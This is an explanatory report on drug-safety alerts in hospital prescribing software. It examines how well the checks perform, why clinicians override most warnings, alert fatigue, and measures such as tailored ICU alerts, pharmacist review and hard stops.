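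Respected sources disagree about which drug combinations should trigger a warning, so a hospital can't settle the matter by choosing one of them. The BNF rated the combination of anti-inflammatory painkillers and thiazide diuretics, a common type of blood pressure tablet, as severe because of the risk of kidney failure. The Leapfrog guidance lists the same combination among those too minor to trigger a warning.

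### Why most warnings are false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that a check catches, and specificity is the share of sound orders it leaves alone. Coleman and colleagues say current systems tend to have high sensitivity but often low specificity. Low specificity matters a great deal because serious errors are rare.

In an example with invented figures, doctors write 1,000 orders and eight contain a serious error, close to EQUIP's rate of one in 155. The check catches 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the other orders.

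- True alerts: 70% of 8 is 5.6, or about 6.
- False alerts: 10% of 992 is 99.2, or about 99.
- Missed errors: 8 − 5.6 is 2.4, or about 2.

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. Here it is 5.6 ÷ (5.6 + 99.2), or about 5%. A doctor who writes 50 orders a day would see about five false alerts a day and one true alert every three or four days.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which matters most.

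| Assumptions | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.6 | 99.2 | 5% |
| Check catches every error | 8.0 | 99.2 | 7% |
| Errors are twice as common | 11.2 | 98.4 | 10% |
| Check wrongly flags 1% of sound orders | 5.6 | 9.9 | 36% |

Catching every error barely raises the share of alerts that are correct, because false alerts still outnumber true ones by 12 to one. Cutting false alerts to a tenth raises that share sevenfold. Patient data help because they reduce false alerts. For example, a rule that warns about every twice-daily enoxaparin order would nearly always be wrong, but also requiring a creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min excludes most patients.

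A check that misses too much can also do harm. Coleman and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of experiments in which people looked for signals with or without an imperfect automatic aid. When the aid caught less than about 70% of the signals (95% confidence interval 56% to 84%), people did worse with it than without it, presumably because they relied on it and looked less carefully. The analysis came from other industries, so the threshold may be different for prescribing, but it suggests that a hospital can't simply remove warnings until doctors stop complaining.

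### Testing live systems with dangerous orders

Hospitals configure their own systems, so the only way to find out what each one catches is to test it. The Leapfrog Group runs a test designed by experts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and the University of Utah. A hospital enters 10 to 14 fictitious patients into its live system, with their ages, diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results. A prescriber then enters a set of dangerous orders, mostly drawn from cases in which real patients were injured or died, and records each warning. The score is the percentage of dangerous orders that triggered a warning or a block.

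The test also includes harmless orders to catch hospitals that claim to have received warnings about everything. Hospitals have six hours to finish, and each year fewer than 1% fail for taking too long or reporting too many warnings on these orders.

Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed results from 2,314 American hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, so the systems still missed about a third of the dangerous orders. Basic checks, such as those for allergies and interactions, scored 85.6%. Advanced checks, including those that use laboratory results or diagnoses, scored only 46.1%, and catching Mrs Hall's overdose requires an advanced check.

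Co and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the knowledge base from the effect of how hospitals had set it up. They ran the test on Medi-Span, a commercial product, outside any hospital and with every warning switched on, then compared the results with those of hospitals that used the same product in 2018. They left out laboratory and monitoring checks because they could not test these on the product alone.

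| Type of dangerous order | Every warning switched on | Hospitals' average |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100% | 97% |
| Wrong route | 50% | 95% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 81% |
| Daily dose too high | 100% | 80% |
| Interaction | 100% | 78% |
| Duplicate | 100% | 75% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's condition | 100% | 36% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| All | 94% | 66% |

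Age warnings scored lowest probably because hospitals had switched most of them off, as they would otherwise appear for a large share of elderly patients. Missing data can't explain the score, because every system holds the patient's age. The 94% is not a sensible target, because doctors would see an enormous number of warnings if all of them were switched on. Hospitals did better than the product on wrong routes, perhaps because many remove dangerous routes from the menu. For vincristine, for example, some offer only injection or infusion into a vein.

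The brand of record system accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores in this study. Classen and colleagues had found 9.9% across a wider range of products and years. In the 2024 test, 16 hospitals in the same group, all using the same record system and knowledge base, had scores ranging from 26% to 89%.

Recent scores are higher, averaging about 75% according to Co and colleagues, and almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024. According to the Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026), 90% of hospitals met its standard for electronic ordering in 2025, up from 66% in 2018. The standard requires a hospital to enter at least 85% of its inpatient drug orders electronically and have warnings for at least 60% of the dangerous test orders (Leapfrog Group, *Factsheet*, 2026), so a hospital can pass while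 its system misses up to 40% of them.

The scores probably overstate how well hospitals do for two further reasons. Taking part is voluntary, and Classen and colleagues think the hospitals that take part care more about safety than the rest. The test patients also have complete records, whereas a real patient's diagnosis may be missing. The test doesn't measure what the doctor does after the warning appears. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which each five-point rise in score was associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions. That is a very large difference for such a small rise, and hospitals with better software may well have been safer in other ways.

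### Review before the order takes effect in China

In the hospitals described so far, doctors can usually dismiss a warning and proceed with the order. In China, national rules issued in June 2018 require pharmacists to review every prescription before the hospital takes payment and dispenses the drug. Qin and colleagues describe how the Third People's Hospital of Chengdu extended this review to its inpatients in 2023.

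The software first checks each order, which takes about five seconds, and grades any problem yellow, orange, red or black, with black the most dangerous. It blocks orders with red or black warnings about allergies, routes or frequencies until the doctor corrects them. For dose, duplicate and kidney-function warnings, the doctor can change the order or ask a pharmacist to judge it. For interactions and contraindications, a black warning goes to a pharmacist, while a red one is only a reminder. Once cleared, the order goes to the nurses, and another pharmacist checks it again at dispensing.

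If this system showed a serious kidney warning, Mrs Hall's doctor would have to lower the dose or persuade a pharmacist that the higher dose was justified. The doctor could not dismiss the warning with one click.

According to the hospital, the software flagged 26% of orders (547,499 of 2.1 million) in 2022, before the review, and under 4% (79,514 of 2.2 million) in 2024. Doctors changed 8.6% of the flagged orders in 2022 and 31.9% in 2024. The share of orders that the hospital counted as acceptable rose from 76% to 98%.

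These figures are a poor measure of how many errors the review prevented. The hospital counted an order as faulty if the software flagged it, and its pharmacists were rewriting the software's rules over the same period. By the end of 2024 they maintained about 90,000 of their own rules. In the intensive care unit, the flagged share fell from 59% to under 4%, but it seems very unlikely that doctors there had been getting more than half their orders wrong. Most of the fall probably came from removing false alarms.

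The number of orders doctors changed after a warning fell from about 47,000 in 2022 to about 25,000 in 2024. Doctors may have been making fewer errors, since the hospital had trained them and counted faulty orders in their performance reviews. The new rules may also have let some errors through. Unlike the Sydney researchers, Qin and colleagues did not have anyone independently check a sample of orders, so their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

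## Why clinicians override warnings

When the software warns Mrs Hall's doctor that 80 mg of enoxaparin twice a day is too much for her kidneys, the doctor can cancel the order, change it to once a day, continue and give a reason, or continue without reading the message. In most hospitals that have measured it, clinicians continue far more often than they change the order. Reviewers who have checked individual overrides have mostly agreed with the clinician, but have found that a sizeable minority put patients at risk.

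### The seconds after an alert appears

Heleen van der Sijs, a hospital pharmacist who led the introduction of electronic prescribing at a Rotterdam teaching hospital, began to study alerts after doctors there told her that they often confirmed orders without reading the warnings. Van der Sijs (2009), in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, writes that a doctor responding to an alert has to read it, understand it, weigh the drug's risk against its benefit, and then click the right button. A failure at any of these steps can leave a dangerous order in place.

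To see where doctors go wrong, a research team asked 18 residents (doctors in specialist training) to enter 36 orders for six invented patients. The researchers told the residents they were testing how easy the software was to use. While the residents worked, the researchers made noise, paged them and reminded them of the time. The orders were designed to trigger 13 alerts, six of which called for a change. Afterwards, the researchers asked the residents to explain their responses.

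The residents handled 63 of 211 alerts (30%) wrongly, taking the wrong action or acting for the wrong reason. They acted without conscious attention in only about eight of these cases. In 40, they applied a bad rule, or a good rule in the wrong situation. For example, one alert warned that the blood pressure drug captopril could cause a sharp fall in pressure in a patient taking the diuretic furosemide. Doctors see this alert often and can usually ignore it, because the danger arises only when captopril is started after furosemide. That was the case in the test, and most residents handled the alert wrongly.

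Some residents made errors because they trusted the alert. It listed a maximum of 2,000 mg a day for the epilepsy drug valproic acid, but the patient had nerve pain, for which the limit is 1,000 mg. Many residents reduced the dose only to 2,000 mg.

In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia about how they respond to alerts. The doctors did not notice some alerts. They recognised others by the title, colour or layout and dismissed them without reading further, which one doctor compared to "whack-a-mole". They found a third group exhausting to interpret. Recognising an alert by its look is quick and often works, but the doctors said that allergy and interaction warnings could look the same. A doctor could therefore mistake the warning about Mrs Hall's kidneys for a familiar,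 harmless one and dismiss it.

The junior doctors also clicked through alerts more readily when a senior had told them to prescribe the drug. Juniors write many orders that consultants have decided on, so an alert often reaches someone who does not feel free to act on it. When an alert went to a whole team, each doctor could assume that a colleague would deal with it.

Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues surveyed doctors and dentists at a Japanese university hospital for *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025). Of the 150 respondents who prescribed, 55% said they sometimes dismissed alerts without examining them. But 39% said an alert had once stopped them from making an error that could have been critical for a patient. Only a quarter of the staff replied, and their answers were not entirely consistent, since 81% called the number of alerts excessive but 51% agreed that the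 number and content were appropriate.

### How often clinicians override alerts

Papers on alerts often state that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of them. The range comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, which found 17 papers on the subject. Nine gave figures, and those nine were all published between 2000 and 2004. Two later papers still quote the range as a description of current practice: *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) and *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025).

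The two ends of the range are each for one kind of alert, not for all the alerts at a hospital. The 96% is for medium-severity interaction warnings in primary care in Boston. The 49% is for allergy warnings at a Boston teaching hospital, and is probably an early figure, because the override rate there rose from about 50% to 75% over five years. In the same review, doctors at one hospital overrode only 27% of the most serious overdose warnings, and primary care doctors in Montreal overrode 35% of interaction warnings.

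Override rates in later studies of hospital inpatients are mostly near the top of the range. In Rotterdam, a pharmacy student watched six residents on two internal medicine wards for five weeks, without telling them what the study was about. The residents entered 515 orders, got 176 alerts and overrode 161 of them. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, researchers counted 24,231 alerts in six intensive care units between July 2016 and April 2017.

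| Type of alert | Overridden, Rotterdam wards | Overridden, Boston intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 98% | 92% |
| Dose | 89% | 97% |
| Duplicate | 80% | – |
| Allergy | – | 84% |
| Kidney function | – | 97% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | – | 2% |
| All | 91% | 89% |

Override rates in Saudi Arabia are similar. Clinicians overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* and 92% of 7,098 inpatient drug interaction alerts in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*.

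Massmann and colleagues report a much lower override rate for a narrower kind of alert. Sanford Health, an American health system, warns clinicians who order certain anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to clear these drugs. Between May 2020 and December 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of the 2,361 alerts (37%). The rate was 14% for hospital inpatients and 52% in primary care. The overall rate was 40% in 2020 and 2024, with a dip to 34% in between.

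The design of these alerts probably helped. They appeared only for patients with a relevant genetic test result, and removing the painkiller was the preselected choice. A clinician in a hurry who clicked the default would therefore have accepted the alert, whereas in many systems the quickest response is to override it.

### Justified and unjustified overrides

An override is justified if continuing with the order is reasonable for that patient. The patient may have taken the drug safely before, there may be no good alternative, or the doctor may plan to watch for the side effect. The record may also be wrong or out of date.

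In the Boston intensive care units, the most common allergy override was for the painkiller paracetamol, but only 10 of 99 such overrides concerned patients with a recorded allergy to paracetamol alone. The rest involved an allergy to a product that combined it with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone. Many of the units' warnings about two drugs that slow clotting appeared because a doctor was replacing one with the other and the software still counted the old order as active. Mrs Hall's doctor would probably get this warning on the day she moves from enoxaparin to tablets, and would be right to override it.

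Two pharmacists judged 2,448 overrides from these units against criteria for each kind of alert and considered 81.6% appropriate. They agreed on 92% of cases before discussion, which shows that they applied the criteria consistently, though other experts might have chosen different criteria. In a separate study of maximum-dose warnings in intensive care, reviewers accepted almost 90% of overrides, and insulin was the drug most often involved, according to PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides*.

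Researchers examined three years of inpatient alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital in Boston and found that clinicians overrode 73% of warnings about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides they checked to be appropriate, but this share varied widely by type of alert.

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
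| Allergy | 96.5% |
| Use the hospital's preferred product instead | 82.5% |
| Change the drug because of the patient's age | 26.4% |
| Change the drug because of kidney function | 2.2% |

Clinicians at this hospital were almost always right to override duplicate warnings but almost always wrong to override warnings about the kidneys. Based on these figures, overriding the kidney warning for Mrs Hall would very probably be a mistake.

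In the intensive care units, however, reviewers judged most overrides of kidney warnings appropriate. About half of the overridden warnings were for potassium or magnesium supplements, and the researchers thought those warnings had little clinical importance. Of the 170 overridden warnings triggered by a recent kidney injury, 88 were for patients whose kidneys were already recovering. The hospital had replaced its own record system with a commercial one in 2015 and lost the rules it had refined over the years, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Whether a kidney warning deserves attention can therefore depend on the rules that trigger it.

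*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the less important drug interaction warnings had already been screened out. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often, and still judged 68% of the overrides appropriate.

Clinicians also accept alerts that they should ignore. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers checked 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, and considered only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. Doctors did not override 182 of the 382 alerts, and even if these included all 28 relevant ones, the reviewers considered at least 154 of them irrelevant. Some of those patients may have gone without a drug that would have helped them.

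### Injuries after an override

Few overrides lead to a detected injury. In three studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, an adverse drug event followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overrides. Of the two studies that also considered whether the injuries were preventable, one found preventable injuries after 0.8% of overrides and the other found none. PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) describes an earlier Boston study of more than 47,000 overrides in intensive care, which identified seven adverse drug events in its sample.

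The later intensive care study followed patients more closely. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the 2,448 overrides. Reviewers who did not know whether each override had been appropriate then looked for injuries of the kind the alert had warned about. They found 56, of which four were definitely due to the drug. The other 52 could have had another cause, such as the illness that brought the patient to intensive care.

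The researchers report 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones, and estimate that the odds of an event were about six times higher after an inappropriate override. Their 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 4.6 to 7.7, is too narrow for a study with only 56 events, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Part of the difference may also come from the method. At least 36 of the 56 events were heart tracings in which the QT interval, the time the heart takes to contract and recover, was longer than 500 milliseconds. A long interval raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm but is not itself an injury the patient would notice. The pharmacists considered the patient's earlier QT interval when they judged the override. A patient whose interval was already long was therefore more likely both to have an override judged inappropriate and to pass 500 milliseconds,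 regardless of the new drug's effect.

One patient, who was already taking the HIV drug ritonavir, arrived with a QT interval of 535 milliseconds. Clinicians overrode a warning and gave the patient the antidepressant trazodone. The patient also received the antipsychotic quetiapine. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers thought the override might have contributed.

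Most of the events followed overrides that the pharmacists had approved. The two rates are consistent with the total of 56 only if they refer to overrides after which the patient received the drug. In that case, about 13 events followed inappropriate overrides and about 43 followed appropriate ones. Clinicians could have prevented at most about a quarter of the events by heeding every alert the pharmacists thought they should have. These figures also suggest that only about 80 of the roughly 450 inappropriate overrides led to the patient getting the drug. The researchers do not explain what happened to the other orders. Nurses or pharmacists may have stopped some of them, and some patients may never have needed the dose.

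### Two accounts of alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means paying less attention to alerts after seeing many that are of little use. One explanation is that clinicians have limited time and attention, so the more alerts they get, the less they can give to each one. A hospital that accepts this explanation would cut the total number of alerts, even if some useful ones went too. The other explanation is that clinicians see so many irrelevant or repeated alerts that they stop expecting a useful one. A hospital that accepts this would try to find and remove the useless ones.

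Ancker and colleagues tested these ideas with the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The researchers could not judge whether each alert was useful, so they counted repeats, meaning the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings were repeats.

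Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients a clinician saw in a year, so patient volume did not explain the pattern.

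The evidence that repeated warnings lower acceptance is weaker for drug warnings. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for the rate to fall. Clinicians who saw more repeated warnings accepted a smaller share, but after adjustment for other factors the difference could have been due to chance.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians respond less to an alert simply because they get used to it. They followed six new reminders from the month they appeared, and acceptance clearly fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, probably because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. But they cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts inviting them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

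The New York study compared different clinicians, so it cannot establish that extra alerts caused them to accept fewer. Clinicians with more alerts per visit may have had sicker patients, and so more good reasons to decline recommendations. The researchers adjusted for the number of conditions each clinician's patients had, but not for every difference between them. They also did not check whether the clinicians' decisions were right.

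Overrides of repeated warnings are especially hard to interpret. If a clinician overrode a drug warning, the chance that they would override it again for the same patient that year was 99.9%. Fatigue could explain this, but a doctor who considered a warning in March and correctly dismissed it has no reason to change the order when the warning returns in June.

Other studies suggest that clinicians take the patient's history into account. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds of accepting an interaction warning were 97% lower if the patient had already received the drug. At Sanford Health, clinicians accepted 96% of the genetic warnings when the patient had never been prescribed one of the painkillers, but only 25% when the last prescription was less than 409 days old. General weariness with alerts would not produce such a large difference among the same clinicians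 seeing the same message. However, clinicians may be too quick to assume that a drug is safe because it has done no visible harm so far.

The junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed complained about irrelevant and repeated alerts, and about several appearing at once, but rarely blamed the number of alerts alone. They also described pagers, phone calls, emails and messages competing with the alerts for their attention, and the software does not record these interruptions. Van der Sijs and colleagues' review saw no link across hospitals between the number of alerts and the share overridden, although it had few studies to compare.

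Irrelevant and repeated alerts therefore seem to matter more than the total number of alerts, but a large total makes the useful ones harder to pick out. Trials in which hospitals changed the alerts, such as the Dutch and hard-stop trials in the next section, provide better evidence of cause than these comparisons.

### Why the override rate is a poor measure

Doctors can be right to override most alerts if the alerts are poor. The hypothetical check in the previous section was right about 5% of the time, so a doctor who judged every alert perfectly would override about 95% of them. A low override rate can also hide errors, since the residents in Rotterdam who accepted the wrong limit for valproic acid would count as having heeded the alert.

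A doctor can also override an alert and still follow its advice. In Rotterdam, 36% of overridden interaction warnings recommended a blood test, which the doctor could order while continuing the drug. The computer would record an override even if the doctor ordered the test. But the doctor may not order it. In the Boston intensive care units, "will monitor" was the reason clinicians gave most often for overriding an interaction warning, and they gave a reason in only 28% of cases. In the Rotterdam simulation, half the residents said they would order a heart tracing after overriding a QT warning, but van der Sijs notes that other studies found doctors rarely did so.

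Several other measures say more about whether alerts are working.

| Measure | Results so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per 100 orders | 34 on the Rotterdam wards, 323 for inpatients in one of the Saudi studies | Does not show which alerts were useful |
| Share of alerts that are relevant | 7.3% in a sample of often-overridden drugs | Experts must read each patient's record |
| Share of overrides that are unjustified | 18% in Boston intensive care, about 40% across the 793-bed Boston hospital | Depends on the reviewers' criteria |
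| Injuries after overrides | 56 after 1,636 overrides in Boston | Rare, and the cause is often unclear |
| Clinicians' own accounts | 81% of Japanese respondents said there were too many alerts | Those who reply may be the most annoyed |

The number of alerts per 100 orders measures the burden on clinicians, which the override rate leaves out. Two hospitals could both have a 90% override rate, but if one had 10 alerts per 100 orders and the other had 300, a doctor who writes 20 orders a day would see 2 alerts a day at the first and 60 at the second. The share of overrides that are unjustified shows how often clinicians continue when they should have stopped. Hospitals need both figures, because they could reduce the burden by switching off useful alerts along with useless ones.

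All these measures are more useful for individual rules than for the system as a whole. In Rotterdam, about 90 different interaction warnings appeared in a typical month, and just 20 of them accounted for 76% of the overrides. The hospital logged only the alerts that doctors overrode, not those they accepted, so it is unclear whether doctors overrode these 20 warnings at a higher rate or simply saw them more often.

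## Ways to make warnings fewer and more useful

A few rules can cause most of the overrides, as in Rotterdam, so a hospital may remove most of the nuisance by changing only those. It can switch a rule off, limit the warning to the patients who need it, send it to a pharmacist, or show it without interrupting the doctor. For a few dangerous orders, it can make the warning harder to dismiss. The table shows what each change would mean for Mrs Hall's overdose.

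| Change | What the doctor would see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the rule off | Nothing | The overdose goes ahead unless staff spot it |
| Show only the highest severity grades | Nothing, if the supplier grades the rule lower | Suppliers disagree about the grades |
| Let patient data decide | A warning, because her clearance is below 30 | The rule fails if the blood result is missing |
| Send it to a pharmacist | A phone call, perhaps an hour later | Pharmacists' time, and delay |
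| Display it passively | A note beside the dose | The doctor can easily miss it |
| Make it a hard stop | A blocked order | Delay, if the doctor had a good reason |

### Switching off a whole grade of warnings

Raising the severity cut-off is the easiest change. Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, did this in January 2014 with one new setting and an email to staff. Its system had shown drug interaction warnings graded "severe" or "intermediate", and the hospital turned off the intermediate ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after.

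After the change, the share of orders that triggered any warning fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Clinicians cancelled 7.4% of the orders with warnings, up from 5.3%, but because fewer orders triggered warnings, the number cancelled fell from about 3,300 to about 2,900.

The researchers also looked separately at orders that triggered exactly one warning.

| Type of warning | Shown before | Accepted before | Shown after | Accepted after |
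|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 19,217 | 398 (2.1%) | 4,461 | 175 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate | 18,544 | 1,429 (7.7%) | 23,290 | 1,799 (7.7%) |
| Allergy | 2,274 | 486 (21.4%) | 2,199 | 394 (17.9%) |

Clinicians did not accept more duplicate and allergy warnings after interaction warnings became rarer. They should have if they had been ignoring good warnings because there were too many. Acceptance of interaction warnings nearly doubled, but the researchers could not tell severe warnings from intermediate ones in the first period, so clinicians may have been accepting 3.9% of the severe ones all along.

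By this count, the hospital's staff saw about 14,800 fewer interaction warnings and cancelled about 220 fewer orders, or one fewer for every 66 warnings removed. Whether that was a good trade depends on how many of those 220 orders were dangerous. The researchers did not measure that, nor did they measure injuries.

A hospital can instead decide one by one whether to turn off its most overridden warnings. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, saw only limited opportunities to do this safely and questioned several reasons for suppressing a warning. They proposed research on milder changes, such as rewording the message or showing it only to some specialties.

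### The Dutch intensive care trial

Nine Dutch intensive care units tested a shorter list of drug interaction warnings, which doctors and pharmacists had chosen for intensive care patients. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the study plan. The G-Standaard, the national source of Dutch warnings, originated outside hospitals. Intensive care patients often have failing kidneys or livers, which makes some interactions more dangerous. But staff monitor these patients continuously, so a combination that would be too risky at home may be acceptable there.

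*Improving medication safety in the Intensive Care by identifying relevant drug-drug interactions* (2020) reports that a national panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists produced the list by assessing 148 interactions in two rounds, each with a questionnaire and a meeting. The researchers planned to choose the interactions by how common they were in intensive care and how severe the G-Standaard rated them. An interaction was to count as relevant if doctors should always avoid the combination, or if it called for monitoring beyond the unit's routine. The panel agreed on 139 interactions and judged 53 of them (38%) irrelevant in intensive care, which left 86.

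Bakker, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2021), in *Clinically relevant potential drug-drug interactions in intensive care patients*, found that 38% of 103,871 patients had received at least one drug combination with a clinically relevant potential interaction. Only half of the potential interactions they detected were clinically relevant.

From September 2018 to September 2019, the nine units switched to the new warnings one after another, in random order. Five of them already had interaction warnings, and in those units the software stopped showing the ones the panel had judged irrelevant. The other four had no interaction warnings before the trial.

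Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, analysed 9,887 adults who had received at least two drugs. High-risk drug combinations averaged 35.6 per 1,000 drug administrations among the 4,353 patients treated before their unit switched to tailored alerts, and 26.2 among the 5,534 treated afterwards. This is a fall of 26%, or 12% after adjustment (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

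The raw figure is misleading because the patients treated before and after the switch came from different mixes of units. Units that switched early treated most of their patients after the switch, and units that switched late treated most of theirs before it. Here is an example with two invented units, each with 1,000 patients and a true fall of 12%.

| | Before the switch | After the switch | Fall |
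|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A, switches early | 400 patients, rate 25 | 600 patients, rate 22 | 12% |
| Unit B, switches late | 600 patients, rate 50 | 400 patients, rate 44 | 12% |
| Both units together | Average rate 40 | Average rate 30.8 | 23% |

Unit A always had the lower rate, and more of the "after" patients came from it, so the combined fall looks almost twice as large as it was in either unit. Having units switch in random order would even this out across a hundred units, but may not across nine. Patients treated before the switch may also have been sicker and needed more drugs. Bakker and colleagues therefore adjusted for the grouping of patients in units and for characteristics that affect how patients fare. The 12% fall is the better estimate and amounts to about four fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 administrations. The team had hoped for 20%.

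The trial does not show that removing warnings caused the 12% fall, which was the combined effect of several changes. In the four units that had no interaction warnings before, the new software added some. Doctors in all nine units were also due to receive training and two reports comparing their unit's interactions with those of the other units.

The main outcome was also exposure to a high-risk combination, which often causes no injury. A patient may need both drugs, and staff may watch for the side effect and catch it in time. In *Adverse drug events caused by three high-risk drug–drug interactions*, researchers used electronic triggers, such as a blood test showing that the blood had become slow to clot, to find exposed patients who might have been injured. The triggers picked out 1,141 patients, or 3.5% of those exposed. Reviewers read the records of 237 of them and found that the interaction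 had injured 155 (65%). If the rest were similar, about 2.3% of exposed patients had an injury that this method could detect.

Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU*, which carries a statement from the Amsterdam hospital that led the trial, reports that staff monitored high-risk combinations better and that patients spent less time in intensive care. The better monitoring is believable, since the remaining warnings were about combinations that need it. The shorter stay is more likely due to some other change during the year, or a difference between units, than to the warnings. If 38% of patients receive a relevant combination, 2.3% of those are injured, and the new warnings prevent 12% of the injuries, about one patient in 1,000 benefits. That could hardly shorten the average stay, even if most injuries went undetected.

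The researchers published one list of drug interactions that deserve a warning in intensive care and another of those that do not. Other units can easily copy the approach by entering the lists into their own systems by hand.

### Using the patient's own data

Hospitals can add patient data to a warning in two ways. The simpler way is to print the data in the message, so that Mrs Hall's doctor would read "clearance 22" beside the advice about the dose. In *Prescriber Response to Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in High-Risk Patients*, the pharmacy professors Horn and Hansten discuss a 2013 trial by Duke, Li and Dexter that added such data for patients at risk of a dangerously high potassium level. The added data did not reduce these patients' exposure to the drug interaction. Horn and Hansten conclude that potentially fatal interactions need a more forceful warning and sometimes a pharmacist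 who steps in.

The other way is to use patient data to decide whether the doctor sees a warning at all. *Evaluation of Context-Specific Alerts for Potassium-Increasing Drug-Drug Interactions* describes a system that used to tell doctors never to combine any two drugs that raise potassium. After the change, doctors saw that message only for patients in real danger. For other patients, the same pair produced either advice to monitor potassium or a note that doctors did not see.

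Rules with more conditions take more work to build and maintain, and each added condition is another way for the rule to fail. For example, an outdated weight in the record can keep the software from warning about Mrs Hall.

### Allergy warnings for drugs the patient has already taken

Allergy warnings are an obvious type to reduce, because the record often shows that the patient has taken the drug before. Clinicians at the hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, overrode 98.9% of allergy warnings in 2023, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Doctors there told the researchers that they often expect these warnings and pick any reason to get past them.

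Masud and colleagues propose that the software search the administration records for earlier doses of the same drug and treat them as evidence that the patient tolerates it. The software would also need to look for signs of a reaction to those doses, such as an order for an antihistamine, and language models could search the clinical notes for other signs. If there were none, the hospital could suppress the allergy warning or turn it into a note that does not interrupt. Some drugs would need an exception, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, which can cause a reaction in a patient who has tolerated it before.

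Clinicians accepted only 1,074 of the year's allergy warnings, and 718 of those concerned a drug the patient had received before. Suppressing every warning of that kind would have removed 70% of the hospital's allergy warnings, but also two thirds of the ones clinicians accepted. In some of those 718 cases, the patient probably went without a drug they could have taken safely, and suppressing the warning would have been an improvement. The hospital would have to review all 718 cases to know how many.

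### Sending the warning elsewhere

If a pharmacist screens out the false alarms first, the doctor hears only about the warnings that matter. Screening takes staff time and delays those warnings, so Mrs Hall could have her first injection before anyone rang the doctor. A hospital without a night pharmacist would need another plan for overnight orders.

Redirecting warnings to pharmacists also shifts the fatigue to them. Drug Topics' *Effective Medication Alert Systems Require Optimization for Improvement* (2026) reports that excessive warnings reduce pharmacists' attention too, making them more likely to miss severe ones. Pharmacists were moderately satisfied with interaction checks but rated allergy and diagnosis checks poorly.

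A passive display, which needs no response, suits drug interactions that are safe as long as staff monitor the patient. Van der Sijs and colleagues suggested it for cases in which staff measure drug levels and other results, and these stay within limits. It would be a poor choice for Mrs Hall's overdose, because a doctor who has not noticed her blood result may not notice a note about it either.

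### Hard stops

A hard stop avoids the override problem by removing the override button. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a randomised trial, published by their team in 2010, of a hard stop for orders combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who ordered the two drugs together, but some clinicians kept doing so.

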